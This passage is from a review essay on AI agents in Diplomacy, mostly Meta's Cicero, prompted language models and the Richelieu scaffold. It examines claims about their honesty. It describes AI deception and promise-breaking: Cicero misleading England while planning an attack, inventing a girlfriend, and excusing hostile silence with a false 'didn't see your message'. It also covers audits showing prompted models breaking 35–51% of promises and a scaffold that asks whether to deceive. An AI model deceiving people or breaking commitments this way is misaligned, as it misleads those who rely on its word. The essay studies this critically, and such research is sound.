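| With board and past orders | 7.94 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With intent as well | 7.70 | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The intent lowered perplexity by 0.24, three times the improvement from the board and past orders. This makes each piece of text about 3% more probable on average, so a human message of 20 pieces becomes about 1.8 times as probable. The result shows that the dialogue model uses the intents, but not that they are correct. The labelling model read each message before labelling it, and any information from the message that it put in the label would help to predict the message.

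The ratings are more direct evidence. With intents, 117 of the 126 messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 105 without them, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Intents also raised the number of messages consistent with the board by four and the number rated high quality by ten, but either gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in consistency with the board came from giving the model the board.

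Both experts co-wrote the paper. They didn't know which model wrote which message, but they chose the positions themselves, picking interesting ones. The ratings may therefore be a poor guide to routine exchanges, which make up much of a game.

Games between programs showed no benefit from intents. Against six programs that imitated human play, Cicero averaged 32.0% of the score with intents and 35.5% without them. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without intents averaged 14.5%, about an equal share. This version also ran without filters, so it sent more messages, which helped it against the imitation programs. Brown and colleagues conclude that such games may not be a reliable test of dialogue.

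Messages also had little effect when Cicero played against copies of itself. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that Cicero gained hardly any more supply centres with real messages than with random ones.

Meta didn't test a version without intents against people, which would have settled the question better. The developers wrote on Reddit that people would probably find such a version frustrating, refuse to cooperate with it and quickly recognise it as an AI. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the intents contributed to Cicero's results in the league.

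### What a message commits Cicero to

When Cicero writes about its own moves for the current turn, the message normally matches the action it plans at that moment. But in fast games, which allow five minutes for negotiation, Meta ran each of Cicero's six conversations on a separate machine so that Cicero could reply in time. Only a message from the player Cicero was writing to could interrupt the writing, so a message to Italy could go out based on a plan that a message from Germany had just changed.

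A message is tied to Cicero's plan only at the moment Cicero writes it, because Cicero keeps revising the plan until the turn ends. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, plans to support an Italian attack on Munich and tells Italy so. If Germany makes a better offer two minutes later and the planner switches to holding, Austria won't give the support it promised. The planner slightly prefers actions that fit Cicero's conversations, but that preference affects the choice only in close cases.

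Cicero also isn't required to tell Italy about the change. A separate model decides whether to write to each player, based on the conversation and the board. It was trained on data from human players and doesn't take Cicero's plan as input. Two added rules make Cicero write more often. It tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years, and it writes to a player if its first plan for the turn has the two of them supporting or convoying each other's units, or attacking the same opponent. Neither rule compares the new plan with what Cicero has already told other players.

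The second rule also means that Cicero makes an extra effort to talk to players it plans to help, but not to players it plans to attack. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a December 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Cicero also sends nothing when the filters reject all of its drafts. A player who has heard nothing from Cicero therefore can't tell why, or whether an attack is coming.

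Messages about later turns are tied even less closely to Cicero's planned moves. If Cicero offers to support another player next year, the offer reflects what the imitation intent model predicts a person would do, and the planner hasn't considered it. Intents also have little control over what Cicero says about other players, because they contain only the orders of the sender and the recipient. The researchers considered intents that covered third parties or set a tone, but these would have been harder to label and to choose.

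Cicero proposes the action that is best for itself among those that either benefit the recipient or are likely to be what the recipient does anyway, given the conversation. A proposal can therefore be bad for the recipient. The two sides' interests probably overlap in most cases, since the planner predicts that players will avoid moves that clearly hurt them, but a player who habitually accepts bad deals could be offered another.

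Cicero's developers describe it as honest. Mike Lewis, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, said that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", though its plans sometimes change. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, wrote as MetaAI_Official in the Reddit session that Cicero only ever lied by accident. Park and colleagues disagree, arguing from game records that Cicero planned some of its deceptions.

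The post also quotes an objection by the writer Gwern, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system and not of its parts. Even if every message is true when Cicero sends it, the planner chooses among true plans by their expected score, and may tend to choose ones that later make a betrayal profitable, without any component representing a lie. Training with intents doesn't rule this out, because it only connects words to the current plan.

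Adam Lerer, another member of the team, said they gave up on deception because Cicero was poor at judging how much a particular lie would damage later cooperation. Cicero has the same difficulty judging the damage from a change of plan, because its value function doesn't take messages as input and so can't account for the promise to Italy.

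## Whether the agents keep their word

Lying is common in Diplomacy, and Meta's researchers presented Cicero as reaching human level without relying on it. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the planner controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests mainly on Cicero writing each message from the orders it plans at that moment. The paper concedes that some messages still contradicted the plan, and it doesn't report how often Cicero's final orders kept the promises in its messages.

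Whether an agent's message matches its plan is a separate question from whether its orders match its message. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of language models in simple repeated games, records each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action. An agent deceives the others if its announcement differs from its plan, and it breaks a commitment if its action differs from its announcement, whether or not it had planned to.

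Cicero's plan is its intent, its announcement is the message it sends, and its action is its final orders. The message hardly constrains those orders.

### The cases in Cicero's logs

In a 2024 survey of AI deception in the journal *Patterns*, Park and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and objected to Meta's claim. They argue that a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. They cite cases where Cicero made commitments it did not mean and cases where it broke them.

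The most serious case comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero allied with England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

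The argument is strong but not conclusive. Cicero recalculates its plan after every message, so it could have dropped the attack while writing to England and returned to it later. The simpler explanation is that Cicero planned to attack throughout and its message was false when it wrote it. Knowing the intent behind that message would settle the question, but the survey relies only on the messages.

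Cicero could also have written such a message without any part of the system planning a lie, though England would be misled either way. A promise to defend England if someone attacks doesn't name an order for the current turn, so the filter that compares drafts with planned moves may not reject it. The dialogue model also receives Cicero's conversation with Germany when it writes to England. People who have just plotted against a neighbour often reassure that neighbour, and the model learned to write from people.

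In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both sides promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it proposed to Germany that they attack England. Although this looks like a change of plan, there may never have been a plan behind the agreement, because a demilitarised zone is meant to last for several turns and Cicero's planner chooses orders only for the current turn.

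Playing Austria in another game, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria. The attack again looks like a change of plan. The explanation is more doubtful, because the dialogue model receives only the planned orders and not the reasons for them. It could still happen to be true, since the planner does forecast attacks. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* acknowledges that intents gave Cicero little control over how it explained its actions. Cicero probably just wrote what a person might write after such an attack.

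In the last case, which did not involve orders, Cicero's infrastructure went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false when Cicero wrote it, but it looks like a text error, since the dialogue model tended to invent facts about its personal life and Meta had added rules to block some of them. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The experiment depended on players not knowing that a program was in that particular game. Meta didn't tell them, and a truthful answer about the outage would have revealed it.

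These cases show that Cicero could mislead people, and in the North Sea case probably about an attack it was already planning, but they don't show how often it did so. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, and the survey quotes a handful of exchanges without counting how many promises Cicero made or kept. The evidence is therefore too weak to support either the survey's statement that Cicero "systematically" betrayed its allies or Meta's description of it as "largely honest". The survey also says that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game by a wide margin, but the effect of deception is hard to separate from that of Cicero's strong tactics.

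### Silence and the excuse afterwards

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that it generally didn't lie about what it was doing. When it planned to attack a player or otherwise annoy them, it stopped writing to them. According to Zijlstra, Cicero drafted messages that were honest about its plans, but the filter that checks whether a message is strategically wise rejected all of them. Cicero also sometimes stopped replying when an ally turned down its plan and proposed one that was worse for Cicero.

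This supports the suggestion on LessWrong that Cicero went silent when no draft passed the filters. One detail of Zijlstra's account doesn't fit the supplement, where the value-based filter removes only the worst drafts in a batch and leaves the others. Several filters together may have caused the silence, or Zijlstra may have simplified the process when he described it nearly four years later.

On the next turn, if Cicero was still working with the player, it often opened with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. People often accepted the move as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, which left Cicero in a much better position.

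The excuse was untrue, because Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it receives a message. According to Zijlstra, Cicero made the excuse because people in the training data often write this after a silence. Meta's checks would do little to stop such an excuse, since a statement about last turn's messages doesn't contradict this turn's planned orders.

The excuse supports Park and colleagues better than the story about the girlfriend does. They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. An excuse that recurs after hostile or selfish moves, and keeps the victim cooperating, comes close to that definition. However, the evidence for it is Zijlstra's recollection, which gives the frequency only as "quite often".

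### Does a change of plan count as a broken promise?

Meta's researchers can reply that Cicero's design allows it to change its plan, as any player may. Negotiation would be pointless if new information couldn't change anyone's moves. A player who promises support and then learns of an attack at home has a good reason to withdraw the support.

Wongkamjan and colleagues, in their study of Cicero's communication, accept that a broken commitment isn't always a lie. They count a commitment as broken if the player's final orders don't include the stated move, and they also treat agreeing to someone else's proposal as a commitment. In one of their examples, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. They still count this as deception because England may order support for a move that never happens.

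That is a good answer to Meta's defence, since England wastes its order whether Germany lied or reconsidered. A person who changes plans can write a quick correction, but nothing in Cicero's design makes it do so, and by Zijlstra's account it tended to go silent when the new plan was hostile.

The design also makes it easy for Cicero to change its plan, because the planner gives so little weight to whether moves fit the conversation. Even if a conversation had made the promised action 99 times as likely as an attack under the anchor policy, Cicero would attack to gain more than about 1.4 percentage points of the score, a tenth of an equal share.

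Cicero may still break few promises, because its planner often has no reason to choose different moves. The promises Cicero makes for the current turn start out as moves the planner already rates as good.

### An audit of prompted models

Prompted models have no planner linking their messages to their moves. Duffy and colleagues measured how often these models kept their promises in games where the tested model played France. They audited eight games each for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Kimi-K2, and used two instances of GPT-4o as judges.

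One judge read France's messages and picked out promises, including explicit commitments ("I will..."), implicit agreements ("Let's...") and conditional offers ("If you..., then I..."). It sorted them into four types:

- defence, meaning non-aggression pacts and promises of protection
- neutrality, meaning staying out of a conflict
- offence, meaning joint attacks
- support for another player's units or position

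If there were several possible promises, the researchers kept the one the judge was most confident about. The other judge compared the promise with France's next set of orders. Its instructions were to count a promise as broken if France attacked after promising not to, supported someone else's attack, or failed to give support it had promised.

The average promise-breaking rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. In what they call a preliminary analysis, Duffy and colleagues found no clear link between this rate and model size. The overall rates for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in the table are estimates that weight the rate for each type of promise by how often the model made it.

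| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Offence | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

Every model broke most of its promises of support and joint attack but kept most of its promises of neutrality. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging understanding of strategic cost, in which models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. But a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many models held with more than half their units. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a particular order correctly. Passive models that understood nothing about strategic cost would show the same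 pattern.

The difference between Kimi-K2 and Gemini is harder to explain that way. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's, and all the models broke such promises often. But if Kimi-K2 had made each type of promise as often as Gemini did, it would still have broken about 48% of its promises. Most of the gap comes from promises of defence and neutrality, which Kimi-K2 broke more than twice as often as Gemini. A player usually breaks those by making a hostile move, so this difference is better evidence of different conduct than any of the figures for support.

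### What the audit counts as a broken promise

Some broken promises of support are probably order errors, because a model has to work out for itself how to write an order that supports another power's unit. If it gets the order wrong, the audit can record the same failure to act as in a planned betrayal.

Only 6–14% of all orders were invalid, and that rate is too low to explain why models broke 66–76% of their promises of support. The invalid rate may well be higher for orders supporting foreign units, but Duffy and colleagues don't report it separately. Models also gave few support orders. Even with the most aggressive prompts, supports and convoys made up only about 10% of Mistral-Small's orders, while support accounted for 35% of its promises in the audit. Mistral-Small may have been promising support even though it rarely supported any units, including its own.

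The audit considers only the next set of orders, so it can also err in either direction. A promise to help next year may look broken this turn, and a pact that lasts one turn before an invasion looks kept. For example, Kimi-K2, playing France, made a deal with Italy in 1906 and invaded several turns later, in the spring of 1908. A check of only the first orders after the deal would have missed the invasion.

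Conditional promises are also hard to check. Kimi-K2's offer to Italy depended on an Italian withdrawal, but the judge that checks promises has no instructions about conditions.

The judges' reliability is another weakness. Duffy and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4o, with different amounts of randomness, on 50 messages. The versions agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.5, halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 68% of the time.

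All three judges were also the same model, so they could agree on a wrong answer, and Duffy and colleagues report no comparison with human judgement. The test used messages, so it probably checked how well the judges found promises, and not how well they decided whether a model had kept one. If the judge that checks orders were wrong at random one time in ten, a model that kept every promise would appear to break 10% of them, which is close to Gemini's rate of 10.4% for promises of neutrality.

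The harness already collects information that could separate lies from mistakes. After each negotiation, it prompts the model to record the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". An audit could compare that record with the messages and the orders, as *When Agents Lie* compares plans, announcements and actions. The judges' printed instructions include only the promises and the orders that followed.

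Another experiment by Duffy and colleagues hints that loyalty might hurt a player's results. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with other players even when it had a large army, and the researchers suspected that this made it reluctant to take territory from allies. In no-press games, it beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their benchmark, a statistically significant difference. In full-press games the gap was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The result fits their suspicion, but Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from negotiating, and the researchers didn't check whether o3 kept its promises.

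### Cicero and prompted models on the same scale

No published audit seems to have applied the same protocol to both Cicero and prompted models. The existing measures use different definitions of a promise and of a broken promise.

| Measure | Players | What it examines | What counts against the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's check of messages against plans | Early version of Cicero | Any message | The message contradicts the orders planned when Cicero wrote it |
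| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Cicero and people | A move that the player states or agrees to | The move is missing from the final orders |
| Duffy and colleagues | Four prompted models | Any commitment, including vague ones | A judge decides that the next orders don't keep it |

Meta found that about 2% of Cicero's messages contradicted its plan. This figure isn't comparable to Kimi-K2's 51.2% because it is a share of all messages, including many that contain no promises, and it excludes every promise that Cicero abandoned later in the turn.

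Wongkamjan and colleagues used a measure closer to the audit of prompted models, but it only detects specific moves. They trained software to translate messages into abstract meaning representation, a notation for who does what to whom. Annotators labelled 8,878 utterances from human games to train and test it. About half contained no planned move, and only 598 described one completely. Most of the rest left out details such as the unit's type or location, and in some the player agreed to something without saying what. The software's output scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with the human annotations, so it will miss or misread many promises. Using this measure and players' own labels, the researchers found Cicero less deceptive than its human opponents.

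The audit of prompted models also lacks a human baseline. In the games collected by Peskov and colleagues, players marked about 5% of their own messages as lies, but that is again a share of all messages, and it leaves out honest changes of plan. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares people and language models on the same scale, but its eight categories cover tactics such as apologies, compliments and reassurance, not whether a player kept a promise.

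A direct comparison looks feasible. Park and colleagues worked from transcripts of Cicero's games, so researchers could run Duffy and colleagues' judges on the messages of both Cicero and the people in those games. That would give a promise-breaking rate for Cicero and a human baseline from the same judges. Cicero faced stronger opponents than the prompted models did, which might give it more reason to abandon a promise, but the comparison would still be fairer than any available now.

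### Promises by newer models in other games

No one appears to have audited whether 2026 models keep their promises in Diplomacy either, but researchers have tested promises in simpler games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six single-round games in which players announce an action and then choose one. The models departed from their announced action in about 56.6% of scenarios.

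That is above the range that Duffy and colleagues found, but a one-shot game has no later turns in which a victim could retaliate. Shi and colleagues also sort the broken promises by their effects. Some benefited everyone, some helped the group at the agent's own expense, and others were selfish or harmed everyone. A promise-breaking rate alone can't distinguish these, and in Diplomacy it would also count a player who abandons an agreed attack to save an ally.

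Shi and colleagues found that most of the models broke promises without any written sign that they were aware of it. *When Agents Lie*, by contrast, found that when GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 broke a public announcement in ten-round games, their private plan had usually already stated the action they went on to take. In the conditions with the most deception, this happened for more than 90% of the broken announcements. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, it was at least 96% in two of the games. One was about sharing a restaurant bill, which tempts everyone to order something expensive, and the other was about going to a bar that is only pleasant if it isn't crowded.

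The difference may come partly from the method. *When Agents Lie* asked the models for a private plan before their announcement, which gave them a place to write down an intention to deceive. Its result suggests that many of the broken promises in Diplomacy could also be planned lies. But Diplomacy players keep receiving offers and threats until the turn ends, so they have more reasons to change a plan they meant to follow.

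*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studied private deals in a game where agents compete to become manager and may offer votes in return for rewards. It concludes that language models are generally unreliable deal partners. Per 100 rounds played by one agent, Claude offered 19.6 deals and Qwen 19.2, while GPT-4o offered 0.5. Grok sent only about one private message of any kind. Quiet models make few promises, so a count of broken promises would favour them. Such a count would also have favoured Cicero on the turns when it stopped writing to the player it was about to attack.

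## Memory, relationship records and self-reflection in prompted agents

A player can notice a broken promise only if it remembers the promise. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so its prompt must include whatever it needs to know about earlier turns.

The negotiation text gets long. In the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, a game that lasts until the end of 1925 has 50 movement turns, with three rounds of negotiation before each. If every model sent two private messages per round, each would send 300 and receive about 300 more. Leading models can take in that much text, but Duffy and colleagues found that orders succeed less often as prompts get longer. Developers therefore build scaffolds in which the model condenses the talks into notes and then plays from the notes.

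### The diary and the ratings

The harness by Duffy and colleagues keeps a private diary for each model. Once the players have exchanged messages, each model receives those messages, the position, its diary, its goals and its current ratings of the other powers. It then writes four things:

- a short summary of what the talks produced, including any agreements
- its intent for the coming turn, including which moves it has agreed to and whether it will carry them out
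- a new rating for each power, on the five-step scale from enemy to ally
- its goals, with any changes

According to the prompt, the model won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it must pass on the key information to its "future self". The order prompt then includes recent diary entries, the ratings and the goals. Its template also has a space for the current round's messages, but Duffy and colleagues don't say whether the harness leaves it empty. The template has no space for messages from earlier turns, so a deal from 1903 can affect an order in 1906 only through what the model wrote about it.

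The ratings are also just text in the prompt, so no rule stops a model from attacking a power it has rated an ally. A one-word rating gives little information. Italy might be rated "friendly" because it has kept its promises, or because it has been polite and has no units nearby.

Cicero has no diary or ratings, because its language networks receive the conversations themselves.

### When the notes are wrong

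Suppose a German army is holding in Bohemia, and Austria asks Italy to help drive it out. Italy agrees to move its army from Venice to Tyrolia in the spring and to support an Austrian attack in the fall. The model playing Austria notes that Italy will support an attack on Bohemia, but not when. In the spring it attacks alone and fails, and Germany now knows that Austria wants Bohemia.

The order history shows that Italy moved an army to Austria's border and supported nobody. Without the details of the deal, that looks like a broken promise and the start of an invasion. Austria might lower Italy's rating to unfriendly and keep its army in Vienna in the fall, just when Italy is ready to help. That would end the alliance even though nobody lied. The model writes each new summary from its old diary and the latest messages, so the mistake can last until Italy mentions the deal again.

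Gaps in an agent's diary can also hide another power's lies. The order history lists what every power did, but only the diary records what they promised. If Austria's diary leaves out an Italian promise of support, Austria won't notice from Italy's orders that Italy broke it.

The diary is also limited evidence of honesty, because the model writes its intent after it has made its promises, whereas Cicero chooses its intent before it writes messages. If a prompted model agrees to support Italy and then notes that it won't, it may have lied, or it may have changed its mind after reading a later message from Germany. Duffy and colleagues describe the summary as a step between negotiation rounds. If the harness runs it after each of the three rounds, an intent from the first round would predate the promises in the second, and comparing the two could show which promises were false from the start.

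The prompt may also affect what the model records. Requiring a model to state whether it will keep an agreement raises the possibility of breaking it, which the model may not have considered. Duffy and colleagues didn't compare this wording with a more neutral one, and they didn't run games without the diary or the ratings.

### Richelieu

A year earlier, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) presented a more ambitious scaffold, *Richelieu*, at NeurIPS. They set out to build a strong full-press player without any data from human games. The agent's main version uses GPT-4 and works through several steps each turn.

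1. *Social reasoning.* The model gets the position and answers what the other countries seem to be planning, which one it most needs to weaken and which would make the best ally against that country.
2. *Planning.* It proposes a sub-goal, such as containing a rival or expanding in one direction. Guan and colleagues added this step because language models tend to favour short-term gains and may overlook a distant country that is becoming too powerful.
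3. *Reflection.* The software searches a memory of past turns for cases where both the position and the sub-goal were similar. The model sees what happened in those cases and how well the sub-goal scored, then revises its own.
4. *Negotiation.* Before it writes to another player, the model answers five questions: whether that player is lying, what the player really wants, whether the player is an enemy, whether it needs to deceive the player, and whether it should change the relationship.
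5. *Action.* It chooses its orders.

Afterwards, the scaffold stores the position, the messages, everyone's orders and the sub-goal. It also scores the sub-goal and updates that score based on the results of later turns. The updates stop once the agent adopts a fundamentally different sub-goal, so that decisions made under the new sub-goal don't affect the old one's score.

Richelieu also gives each player a credibility score. After a turn, it checks whether the player's statements were true by comparing them with what the player then did, and adjusts the score. When it judges a new message, it considers this score, similar messages in its memory, and, most importantly, whether the message fits the goal it has already inferred for that player. If Italy seems to want Austrian territory, for example, an Italian promise to leave Austria alone is suspicious even if Italy has been honest so far.

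Cicero's planner makes a similar check, but it uses a trained value function, while Richelieu relies on the language model's estimate of what Italy wants. Unlike the harness by Duffy and colleagues, Richelieu records credibility separately from friendship, so it can represent a truthful enemy or a dishonest ally, which a single scale from enemy to ally can't.

The question about whether to deceive makes lying an option in every conversation. Guan and colleagues give an example in which England proposes that Richelieu, playing Germany, join it in attacking France. Richelieu suspects a trick and pretends to accept. It then offers France peace so France can concentrate on defending against England, and it keeps its unit in Belgium. England attacks Belgium and fails.

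### Learning without changing the weights

Richelieu fills its memory by playing against itself, with one copy controlling each of the seven countries. Unlike the self-play that trained Cicero and Diplodocus, these games only add cases for the reflection step to search and do not change the language model.

This kind of learning is limited because only a few cases fit into a prompt, and as the memory grows, the closest matches may be almost identical and add little. Guan and colleagues found that results improved with self-play and then levelled off.

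The Richelieu paper illustrates the effect of self-play with two similar positions in which the agent plays France. France is fighting Austria, while Russia is about to defeat Turkey. Before self-play, Richelieu turned down Austria's offer of an armistice and kept attacking, and Russia won the game. After self-play, it identified Russia as the main future threat and offered Austria peace, although it was winning that war. The two agreed to exchange Naples and Munich, Austria turned its units towards Russia, and France finished with the most supply centres. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it shows what the memory can do, but not how often it helps.

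Richelieu doesn't depend on human games, but its instructions include human advice, such as allying with distant countries against neighbours, preventing any one power from dominating, and expecting lies. GPT-4 was probably also trained on a good deal of writing about Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues count Richelieu's self-play as domain-specific training. This is reasonable even though the weights stay fixed, because the agent enters a match with experience stored from earlier games of Diplomacy.

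### What each part contributed

Guan and colleagues tested the scaffold by adding one part at a time. In each game, three powers used Richelieu and four used Cicero. A power wins if it reaches 18 centres. If none does, the game is a draw, and the table shows how often a power had the most centres at the end. A power counts as defeated if it loses all its centres or another power wins.

| Parts in use | Win | Most centres in a draw | Defeated |
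|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 0.7% | 94.6% |
| + social reasoning about others | 0.7% | 1.2% | 87.5% |
| + sub-goals | 3.3% | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| + negotiation questions | 3.8% | 5.8% | 57.3% |
| + reflection with memory | 5.2% | 6.6% | 48.7% |
| + self-play | 6.7% | 8.5% | 44.4% |

GPT-4 alone hardly ever won against Cicero. Setting sub-goals helped most, cutting the defeat rate by 22 percentage points, and it requires no memory of other games. Assessing the other powers, the part most like the ratings in the later harness, did little by itself. Memory and self-play together raised the win rate from 3.8% to 6.7%. Guan and colleagues typically played 1,000 games per test, so chance would seldom produce a gain that large.

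Because the parts were added one after another, the table doesn't show how much each one helps alone. Social reasoning may have mattered more than its row suggests, since the model uses it to choose sub-goals. Removing one part at a time from the complete agent would test this, and would also show whether memory still helps a model that plans well without it.

Self-play improved Richelieu's win rate relative to Cicero's by a little over two points with each of four language models. With Llama 3, Richelieu went from 2.3 points behind to almost equal. With Spark Desk, a Chinese model, it went from 3 points behind to 0.7 behind, and with ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, from 4 behind to 1.6 behind. With GPT-4, it went from 1.5 points behind to about 0.7 ahead. The memory seems to have raised every model's results without closing the gaps between them.

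### Richelieu against Cicero

The claim that a prompted model outperformed Cicero is based on the result with GPT-4. Guan and colleagues ran the match in two arrangements, and Richelieu won slightly more often per power in both.

| Arrangement | Agent | Win | Most centres in a draw | Survived a draw | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Richelieu, three Cicero | Richelieu | 6.83% | 8.63% | 39.95% | 44.60% |
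| | Cicero | 6.03% | 6.90% | 41.87% | 45.20% |
| Three Richelieu, four Cicero | Richelieu | 6.70% | 8.30% | 40.77% | 44.23% |
| | Cicero | 6.10% | 7.03% | 41.90% | 44.98% |

Guan and colleagues write that the improvement in the win rate "is not significant" but is large relative to Cicero's rate. Their tables have no margins of error. If each arrangement had 1,000 games, chance alone would produce a gap in wins at least this large about one time in ten.

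Richelieu's lower defeat rate largely reflects its higher win rate, so it isn't separate evidence. When one power wins, the other six count as defeated, and because someone won outright in about 45% of the games, most defeats came from another power winning.

The draws are better evidence for Richelieu. When first places in draws are counted along with outright wins, a Richelieu power came first about 15.2% of the time and a Cicero power 13.0%. Over 2,000 games, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. Guan and colleagues also report that Richelieu scored about 10% higher under the C-Diplo tournament scoring system, which gives an outright winner 93 of a game's 99 points and the leader in a draw a 37-point bonus, so it mostly rewards coming first.

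Cicero's strength in these games is uncertain because Guan and colleagues don't report how much computing power it had, how long it could plan or how many messages the players could exchange. Cicero replans after every message, and a version with less time to do so could easily lose a point or two.

Cicero also faced unusual opponents, since it learned to forecast orders from human messages and GPT-4 probably negotiates in a different style. Each game included three or four copies of each agent, which may help whichever agent cooperates better with its own copies. Meta's own tests mostly placed one agent among six copies of another, and such games would be easier to interpret. Other researchers could repeat the match, since Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY* page offers Cicero's code for download and the model on request.

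Negotiation probably doesn't explain Richelieu's lead over Cicero, because Richelieu's score was also about 10% higher in no-press games, where players can't communicate. In those games, it beat five older programs too, including SearchBot and DORA, by what Guan and colleagues call a clear margin. A better negotiator might still be expected to have an advantage over Cicero in full-press games, since Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero can win most games but hasn't mastered communication and persuasion.

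That no-press result is surprising, given how badly GPT-4 played without the scaffold. By contrast, an agent in *DipLLM* (2025) that relied only on prompting underperformed in matches with programs built for the game. The two studies used different scaffolds, so both results could be right, but the second makes it risky to conclude from Richelieu that a good prompt is enough for tactical play.

The 2025 models in the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues played against copies of a small model, so those games can't show whether the large improvements in language models since GPT-4 and Llama 3 have been enough to overtake Cicero. The best evidence is still a 2024 agent's narrow lead over a version of Cicero with unpublished settings.

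### Memory across games in a 2026 study

Richelieu's memory extends over many games, unlike a diary, which covers only one. The more recent *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) also carried memory from game to game, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. It shows how memory can change the whole game without making anyone a better player. Seven copies of the model played a variant of Diplomacy on a map of ancient China with 27 supply centres. A player needs 14 to win outright, and if nobody gets there in 20 rounds, the leader wins.

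After each game, every agent reviews what happened and writes down lessons. Each lesson consists of a situation, some advice and a level of confidence. One example is "A small state must cling to terrain and position, not merely to promises". Before an agent chooses its orders in a later game, it sees up to eight of its own lessons. The software ranks them by

0.5 × relevance + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × confidence

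Relevance depends on how many features, such as the level of threat, the old and new situations share. No more than two lessons can come from the same game. The agents can't see one another's lessons. The memories build up over a series of games, which Chan calls a campaign, and a new campaign starts with none.

The experiment was mainly about divination and consisted of 61 games in six conditions. In most conditions, the agent playing Han, the weakest state, had to interpret a passage from the *I Ching* or a spread of Tarot cards every round before acting. In the control condition, it received a general prompt to reflect on threats and allies.

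Yan won 7 of the 11 control games. Qin won 5 of the 10 games with Tarot cards but none of the 10 with the full *I Ching* treatment, and Han never won. But in a separate test on 40 fixed positions, with no memory and no live opponents, neither the *I Ching* nor the Tarot cards changed how often Claude held its units. Chan concludes that the effect came from memory, from the interaction of seven agents, or from both.

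One result points more directly to memory. On this map, Chu can invade Qin's home territory through a single corridor, and it did so more often in later games of a campaign than in earlier ones. A second campaign showed the same increase. Over the first ten games, Chu invaded in 4 with the *I Ching* and in 5 without it. In a statistical model with both factors, a game's place in the campaign predicted an invasion (p = 0.006) but the *I Ching* did not (p = 0.55). Only memory carried over between games, so it probably caused the increase. Chu may have learned to attack, or Qin may have learned something that left it exposed. No campaign ran with memory switched off, which would have tested this properly.

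Another comparison changed only how Han reflected between games. When it wrote its lessons in terms of the *I Ching* but got no *I Ching* passages during play, 6 of 10 games stalled, meaning that no supply centre changed hands for three rounds in a row. None of the 11 control games stalled, nor did any of the 10 games in which Han also had the passages. The pattern is hard to explain, and Chan offers only a hypothesis.

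The p-values for these comparisons are too low because they were calculated as if every game were independent. Each condition was essentially one campaign, and the games in a campaign share a history, so a chance event in the first game could lead to a lesson that affects the next nine. Campaigns with the same *I Ching* treatment also differed widely, with Chu invading in 40% to 100% of games. Ten games from one campaign are therefore closer to one observation than to ten.

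The study also doesn't measure whether memory makes an agent play better, because all seven agents had it and one agent's gain was another's loss. Richelieu's match against Cicero is more informative here because only one side's memory grew.

Han kept 96–100% of its promises of peace in every condition, though this figure doesn't cover promises of support. The models in the audit by Duffy and colleagues broke promises of neutrality and defence much more often. The difference may be partly due to the newer model, but a small state that keeps its units at home also has little opportunity to break a peace, and Han held with 44% of its orders in the control games.

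### Tests of memory and reflection in other games

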